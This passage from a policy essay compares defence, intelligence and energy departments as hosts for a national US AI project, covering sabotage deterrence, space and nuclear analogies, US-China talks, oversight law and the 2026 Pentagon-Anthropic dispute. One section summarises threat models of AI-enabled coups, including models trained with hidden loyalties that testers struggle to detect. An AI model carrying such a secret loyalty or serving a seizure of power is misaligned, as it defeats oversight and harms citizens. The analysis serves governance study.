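They describe a ladder of actions that a rival could take:

1. spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. secretly damage the training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often;
3. openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply;
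4. bomb the data centre or its power plant;
5. attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A project would struggle to protect itself against all of these threats. Putting a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and spies or hackers could still reach it. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore expect that a government aware of the danger would not attempt a monopoly.

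*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that tight security could make an attack more likely, because a rival that can't steal the project's results may decide that force is its only option. Security on that scale would probably also require extreme centralisation, which would let a single strike do more damage. Tight security is the main advantage of putting security agencies in charge, but it could make the project look more dangerous from outside.

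But this kind of deterrence may be less reliable than its supporters think. Barnett and Scher say it is stable only if governments can see each other's progress and have a good chance of disrupting it. Sabotage may also gain too little time to be worth the risk of war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and his co-authors use as an example, probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. The rival might also have less to fear than Hendrycks and his co-authors assume. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

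The argument doesn't depend directly on which agency leads the project, since a civilian department could seek a monopoly as easily as a defence ministry. Past attacks suggest that calling a project civilian offers it little protection. Iran's civilian atomic agency ran the plant that the Stuxnet computer worm damaged, and in 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that France had sold to Iraq for research.

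Japan has more than 40 tonnes of plutonium from its civilian power programme, enough for thousands of bombs, and nobody has attacked it. Its alliance with the United States protects it, but international inspectors also check the plutonium regularly. This suggests that rivals care more about whether they can verify a project's purpose than about who runs it.

The agency could still make verification easier or harder. Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to inspect one another's data centres so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers. An intelligence agency would be the least likely to allow this, and if it refused, rivals would have to guess what its data centres were for. Hendrycks and his colleagues also advise putting large data centres far from cities to keep people out of danger. By this standard, a military base near Washington, as the Special Competitive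 Studies Project proposes, would be a poor site, and so would the Livermore laboratory near San Francisco.

### NASA and the other space programme

The United States has used the civilian label before, for its space program. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Congress passed the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*. The act declared that space activities should serve "peaceful purposes for the benefit of all mankind" and put a new civilian agency, NASA, in charge of them. However, it left weapons and other military space work to the Defense Department, and let the president decide cases where responsibility was unclear.

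Congress also required NASA to share its results. Counsel Stack's *51 U.S.C. § 20112 (Functions of the Administration)* reproduces the current wording, which calls for "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination of information" about the agency's work. The word "appropriate" allows some secrecy, so a similar duty would not force an AI project to publish model weights. But officials would have to justify withholding a finding, unlike in a classified programme, where secrecy is the default.

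NASA's civilian status helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate. In 1962 NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to exchange weather satellite data, and in 1975 American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The US Air Force would have found it much harder to arrange either.

Creating a civilian space agency did not prevent a race, and NASA ran the American side of the race to the Moon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), summarising earlier work, notes that national prestige was a powerful motive in that race. Military space work did not slow down either. The CIA and the air force were building spy satellites when Congress created NASA, and they disguised the launches as a scientific programme.

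The US government also used NASA's reputation as cover. When the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA announced that one of its weather research aircraft was missing. Soviet leaders then revealed that they had captured the CIA's pilot alive.

Soviet analysts later became suspicious of the space shuttle, another NASA project. They couldn't see how it would save money, as NASA claimed it would, and calculated in 1976 that it could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Soviet Union built its own shuttle, Buran, partly in response. The United States had no plan to use the shuttle as a bomber, but the analysts had some grounds for suspicion, because the US Air Force had influenced its size and wing design.

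### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that nuclear states share materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States helped dozens of countries obtain research reactors and trained their scientists.

Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor, which started up in 1960, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes only, but the agreements did not provide for international inspections. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor. India's civilian atomic energy department had led the work, and India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

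Pakistan did not accept that description. Its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said his country would not give in to nuclear blackmail, and Pakistan sped up its own weapons programme. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear suppliers agreed on stricter export rules.

A civilian AI project that gave other countries its weights would face a worse version of the same problem. CIRUS took years to produce enough plutonium for a bomb, but a government could begin retraining a model for military use on the day it received the weights. Online access without the weights would be safer, because the project could monitor requests and cut users off.

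But Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors now check civilian nuclear sites in most countries that have them. Governments found it easier to accept inspections as a condition of civilian help than to open their weapons plants. The mistake with India was supplying the reactor before those checks were in place.

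### What allies would share

Intelligence alliances usually share more sensitive information than scientific partnerships do, but include fewer countries. In the Five Eyes alliance, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exchange much of the communications intelligence they collect. A member normally can't pass another's secrets to an outsider without permission. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has 25 member states and publishes its results, but it doesn't work on military secrets.

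The NSA's closest partners are the other members of Five Eyes, which leaves out the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. This is a problem for an intelligence-led project because those three have the chip companies that would matter most to an allied partnership like Belfield's. Some allies might also hesitate to trust the NSA after reports in 2013 that it had monitored the German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

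Whether the project is labeled civilian or military probably matters more to allied scientists than to rival generals. The European Union's main research fund has mostly funded only civilian applications, and in 2017 the Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its opposition to research for military purposes. A university in Delft or Tokyo might therefore join an Energy Department project but refuse a Pentagon one. But this advantage of civilian control may be shrinking, because European governments have become much more willing to pay for military technology since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

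Civilian departments can share highly sensitive secrets as well. The Energy Department's laboratories exchange warhead design information with Britain under a 1958 agreement, which restored the cooperation that the 1946 Atomic Energy Act had cut off. The United States has never given most other allies similar access. How much it shares with an ally depends more on what Congress permits and how far the government trusts that ally than on which department holds the secrets.

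### Inspectors and safety findings

A civilian department would find it easier to admit foreign inspectors. Since 1980 the United States has let the IAEA inspect its civilian nuclear sites, except those with direct significance for national security. But an AI agreement with the same exception could exclude almost any site that trained frontier models from inspection.

Defence departments can admit inspectors too, when a treaty requires it. In 1988 the Pentagon set up an agency to escort Soviet inspectors under a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, Soviet and then Russian inspectors kept a permanent post at a privately run missile factory in Utah.

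Those inspectors mainly had to measure the missiles that left the factory. An inspector at an AI facility would have to find out what model a computer was training without learning how the model worked. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was obeying the agreement. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the system, which would be difficult if either had built it.

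Exchanging safety findings is easier, and again civilians aren't the only ones who can do it. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the coded locks the United States was adding to its nuclear weapons, partly because he wanted the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. But in the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks, for fear of revealing too much about its own. Officials running an NSA project would have the same fear about almost everything they knew.

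Congress can also close a civilian channel. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with China unless the agency gets special permission, including a certification from the FBI. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories held exchanges in the 1990s until the spying allegations of 1999 ended them. A civilian AI project that wanted to share safety research with Chinese scientists would need clear permission in law, or the first scandal could end the work.

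### The US-China dialogue

Neither a defence ministry nor an AI agency has led the latest American talks with China on AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* that by September the delegations were discussing AI alongside trade.

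On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next talks due by November. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the announcement did not identify the agencies that would run the channel or the incidents it would cover. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks "an important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology (Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

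Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the US side of the AI dialogue with China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees economic policy, to create it. In a November speech Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). His role shows that the department running an AI project need not be the one that negotiates about it. But his department also helped write the November chip restrictions, so Beijing is discussing safety with an official partly responsible for measures it resents.

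The Treasury would need technical help to run the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree which ones to share with each other. He suggested staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. A Pentagon undersecretary is designing the US reporting system, so a warning to Beijing might have to start with a defence official. If an accident revealed a secret capability, that official would have a reason to delay the warning.

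The talks have also touched on military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

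A finance ministry can't turn such a promise into rules for commanders. The armed forces would have to decide what counts as a major action and how a human should approve it. The US and Chinese militaries already have some practice at talking to each other. In November they held their regular maritime safety talks in Shanghai, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

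Civilian talks may survive a crisis slightly better than military ones. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military channels with the United States. The two countries' leaders agreed to restart the climate talks about three months later, but took more than a year to agree to resume high-level military contacts. One episode is limited evidence, and AI is much more closely tied to military power than climate policy is.

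Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so an inspection treaty looks unlikely soon. Before a national project began, Washington could still use the new channel to tell Beijing what the project was for, which department would answer an urgent call, and which kinds of accident it would report. China might not believe the stated purpose, but it could test the other two commitments.

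## How each could be overseen and its abuse prevented

A model that can break into a rival's networks could also read citizens' messages, identify a president's critics or help plan the arrest of opposition leaders. The people best placed to misuse a national AI project would be the president, a military commander, the head of the agency in charge and the contractor that trained the model. A president can dismiss a commander or an agency head, and the agency can cancel a contract. Stopping a president is harder, because someone outside the executive branch must intervene or subordinates must refuse to obey.

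### The outside checks

Each arrangement would bring different overseers and different legal limits.

| | Defence | Intelligence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main committees in Congress | Armed services, with about 80 members | Intelligence, with about 40 members | Energy and science, plus armed services for weapons work |
| Can the agency's leaders halt an inspector general's inquiry? | Yes, on national security grounds | Yes, on national security grounds | No |
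| Can GAO sue for records? | Yes, for most | Not for foreign intelligence records | Yes, for most |
| Main limit on domestic use | Posse Comitatus Act | Surveillance law and Executive Order 12333 | The powers Congress has given it, and general privacy law |

Even some committee members may not hear about the most secret work. A president can limit notice of a sensitive covert action to eight people: the party leaders in both chambers and the top two members of each intelligence committee. For some special access programmes, the defence secretary can limit notice to the senior members of the defence committees. A similar rule covers the Energy Department's secret nuclear weapons programmes, so officials could also hide a civilian project from most of Congress by attaching it to the weapons work.

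Telling a few legislators about a technical programme is a weak check on it. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had the NSA collect some communications inside the United States without court orders, and only a handful of members of Congress knew. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff. A legislator would have at least as much trouble judging whether an AI model had a hidden loyalty.

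Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse from inside each department. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry involving intelligence or military plans, though he must explain his decision to Congress. The director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA have similar powers. The energy secretary does not, which is an advantage of housing the project in that department. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those for defence and energy. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the officials.

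Courts can act only when someone brings a case, and people rarely know that a secret programme has affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who sued couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

Outsiders can also use open-government laws to challenge a project in court. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports on a lawsuit over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk. Three watchdog groups say the panel broke the law on advisory committees by shutting out the public. In November 2026 the judge ordered the Pentagon and its contractor to preserve the panel's records, but had not yet decided whether the panel was legal. The groups could not have sued if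 the Pentagon had kept the panel's existence secret instead of announcing it.

Whistleblowers in secret work depend on the officials who handle their complaints. An intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who passes credible ones to the agency's head. The head must then send them to the congressional intelligence committees within a week. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees for weeks. A national AI project would need a channel to Congress that bypassed the project's leaders, particularly if an intelligence chief was in charge.

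### Limits on domestic use

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops to put down a rebellion or to enforce federal law when ordinary means fail. In September 2025 a judge found that the administration had broken the 1878 act by using troops for police work in Los Angeles, but an appeals court put his order on hold within days.

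The Posse Comitatus Act would restrain a Pentagon AI project less than it restrains soldiers. Congress lets the armed forces lend equipment to the police and share information with them, so the Pentagon could probably lend a model to a police force that then made the arrests itself. It's also unclear how the act would apply to an army-owned AI agent that acted without any soldier's involvement, and no court has had to decide.

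Intelligence agencies work under more detailed rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a special court's approval before an agency taps the communications of someone in the United States. President Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981 covers much of the remaining intelligence work and lets agencies collect information about Americans only under procedures the attorney general has approved. Federal law also forbids covert action meant to influence American politics or public opinion, a ban that would matter if an agency had a very persuasive model.

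Congress and presidents wrote these rules after serious abuses. From 1967 to 1973, the NSA kept a watch list of more than 1,600 Americans, including Martin Luther King and two senators, and passed on what it intercepted. During the same period, the army sent plainclothes agents to report on civilian protesters.

The intelligence rules have gaps that AI would widen. Agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine location records, purchases and posts into a profile of almost anyone. A president can also rewrite an executive order alone. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it but has "modified or waived it", so the public might not know the rule had changed.

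No equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act applies to the Energy Department. Its intelligence office must follow Executive Order 12333, and the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens use their right to free speech. Otherwise, the main limit is that Congress has given it no general power to police the public. The department has armed guards at its sites but no soldiers or detectives, so an energy secretary who wanted to suppress opponents would need help from another agency.

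A civilian agency could also misuse the model against people inside the United States. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, ran a secret programme from 1956 to 1971 to disrupt political groups, and sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the use of the military in domestic law enforcement, but no similar law would stop the Energy Department from lending a model to the FBI or the immigration service, the agencies with the most power over people inside the country. Congress would have to attach the limits on domestic use to the model itself, so that they applied to any agency that used it.

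### When AI replaces the people who can refuse

All these laws depend on people obeying them, or objecting when others don't. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him and officials to carry out his decisions. If AI systems could do that work, he would need far fewer people to cooperate. They argue that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try to seize power this way, and that established democracies would not be immune.

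Davidson and his co-authors identify three sources of danger:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who trains a model could make it serve him while it appears to serve the government. Testers would find this hard to detect.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves, and use them to gain power.

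Aschenbrenner treats the military chain of command as a proven safeguard, and there is good evidence that soldiers' refusal to follow orders matters. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators out. Within hours, the legislators voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote partly to the soldiers' reluctance.

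But this supports Davidson and his colleagues as much as Aschenbrenner. The safeguard in Seoul was that hundreds of people hesitated, and an AI system trained to follow orders would not have hesitated. Developers could train a model to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more consistently than a frightened conscript. But someone would still have to decide which orders the model treats as illegal, and a president could ask for a version without the refusals. The record of the chain of command, though strong evidence about human armies, is therefore weak evidence about armies that depend on AI.

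Because the armed forces have the weapons, AI that is loyal to one leader would be most dangerous there, even if the Energy Department builds the models and hands them over. The risk of secret loyalty depends on who trains and inspects the model, so it helps to have one department build it and another examine it. Exclusive access would be worst in an intelligence project, where few outsiders would know what the system could do. The chain of command is better at stopping a rogue contractor or general than at stopping a president, who is at the top of it.

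Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules on use, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, but a project that merged the companies would leave only one. To keep some of the benefit of having several suppliers, the government could leave at least one capable company outside the project, or give Congress and the courts their own access to the models to check the project's claims.

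### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier can limit what the government does with its model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the dispute began.

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that restricted its use. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

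On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

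On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

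Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. The next morning, Emil Michael, his undersecretary for research, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said the limits existed only in the contract. Once the military had installed a model, Anthropic could not see how the military used it, change it or switch it off. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court, it said the government was punishing it for speaking in public.

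The government mainly argued that the president and his appointees should decide how to use lawful military tools, because they answer to voters and a company doesn't. Michael said that Anthropic had wanted commanders to call it in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. He also feared that the company would build its own moral judgements into future models without telling anyone. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

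Michael fears a version of the secret loyalty that Davidson and his colleagues describe. The fear is reasonable in general, since nobody can fully test a model for hidden behaviour, but it is weak evidence against Anthropic in particular. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same fear would apply to every supplier and to a national project's own staff.

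### What the courts decided

Different courts reviewed the two designations and reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the designation made under a 2010 defence procurement law. She found that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law also concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she said Anthropic was not one. She thought the government had undermined its case by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, because in doing so it treated the company as essential to national security.

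On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on a 2018 law that covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require it. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms.

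Lin had read the same facts differently. She noted that the researchers were using the ordinary commercial model, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation. The courts also disagreed about motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court concluded that the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy played no part.

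Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the measures she reviewed, but the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision was public at the start of December.

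The Pentagon has replaced Claude for much of its work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported the plan in September. On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits that, according to Lin, the company refused to drop.

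### Who sets the limits

The dispute suggests that a supplier's limits last only as long as the government accepts them. The Pentagon could turn to other companies, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Trump's order. Slashdot reports that 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their companies not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, but the companies were free to ignore it. The appeals court's ruling may weaken suppliers further because, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, agencies could use the 2018 law against other American companies whose restrictions get in their way.

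A national project would probably remove even this check. If the government owned the weights or had merged the companies, no supplier would be left to refuse a use or set limits in a contract. Some people would welcome that, because company executives are unelected and might set limits that most voters would reject, or drop sensible ones to win a contract. But a standard of "all lawful uses" adds no limits beyond those in law, and no federal statute specifically bans lethal autonomous weapons. Congress would have to pass the limits that Anthropic tried to put in a contract, or openly decide against them.

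The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could not fill this gap, because it would judge only technical safety.

### The same president

A serious objection to the whole comparison is that the defence and energy secretaries both answer to the president, who can dismiss either of them. The Anthropic dispute gives this objection some support. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department, the health department and NASA had cut off at least some use of Claude or begun to. The nuclear weapons branch of the Energy Department issued stop-work orders. These civilian agencies moved faster than the Pentagon, which had six months to stop using it.

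Still, an order to give up a piece of software is easy to obey, so obeying it is weak evidence of whether officials would help to spy on the president's opponents. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the tax service a list of Democrats to investigate. The tax chief took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, so he locked the list in a safe. Both men answered to Nixon, but their refusal worked because the White House needed the tax service's staff to do the audits. If a model could search tax records itself, a president would need only one willing person with access.

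Judges may also defer to some departments more than others. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it did not want to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An energy secretary could ask for the same deference, especially for weapons work, but would have a weaker claim to it for designing medicines or analysing tax records.

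The objection is strongest against the hope that a civilian secretary would stand up to a determined president. It is weaker against differences that Congress has written into law, such as the rule that the energy secretary cannot halt an inspector general. Congress could extend that rule to a project in any department. It could also require two separate departments to approve any use of the model on people in the United States, and require a record of each use to be sent to cleared technical staff who work for Congress. A president could still break such a law, but he would need help from more people, including some who do not work for him.
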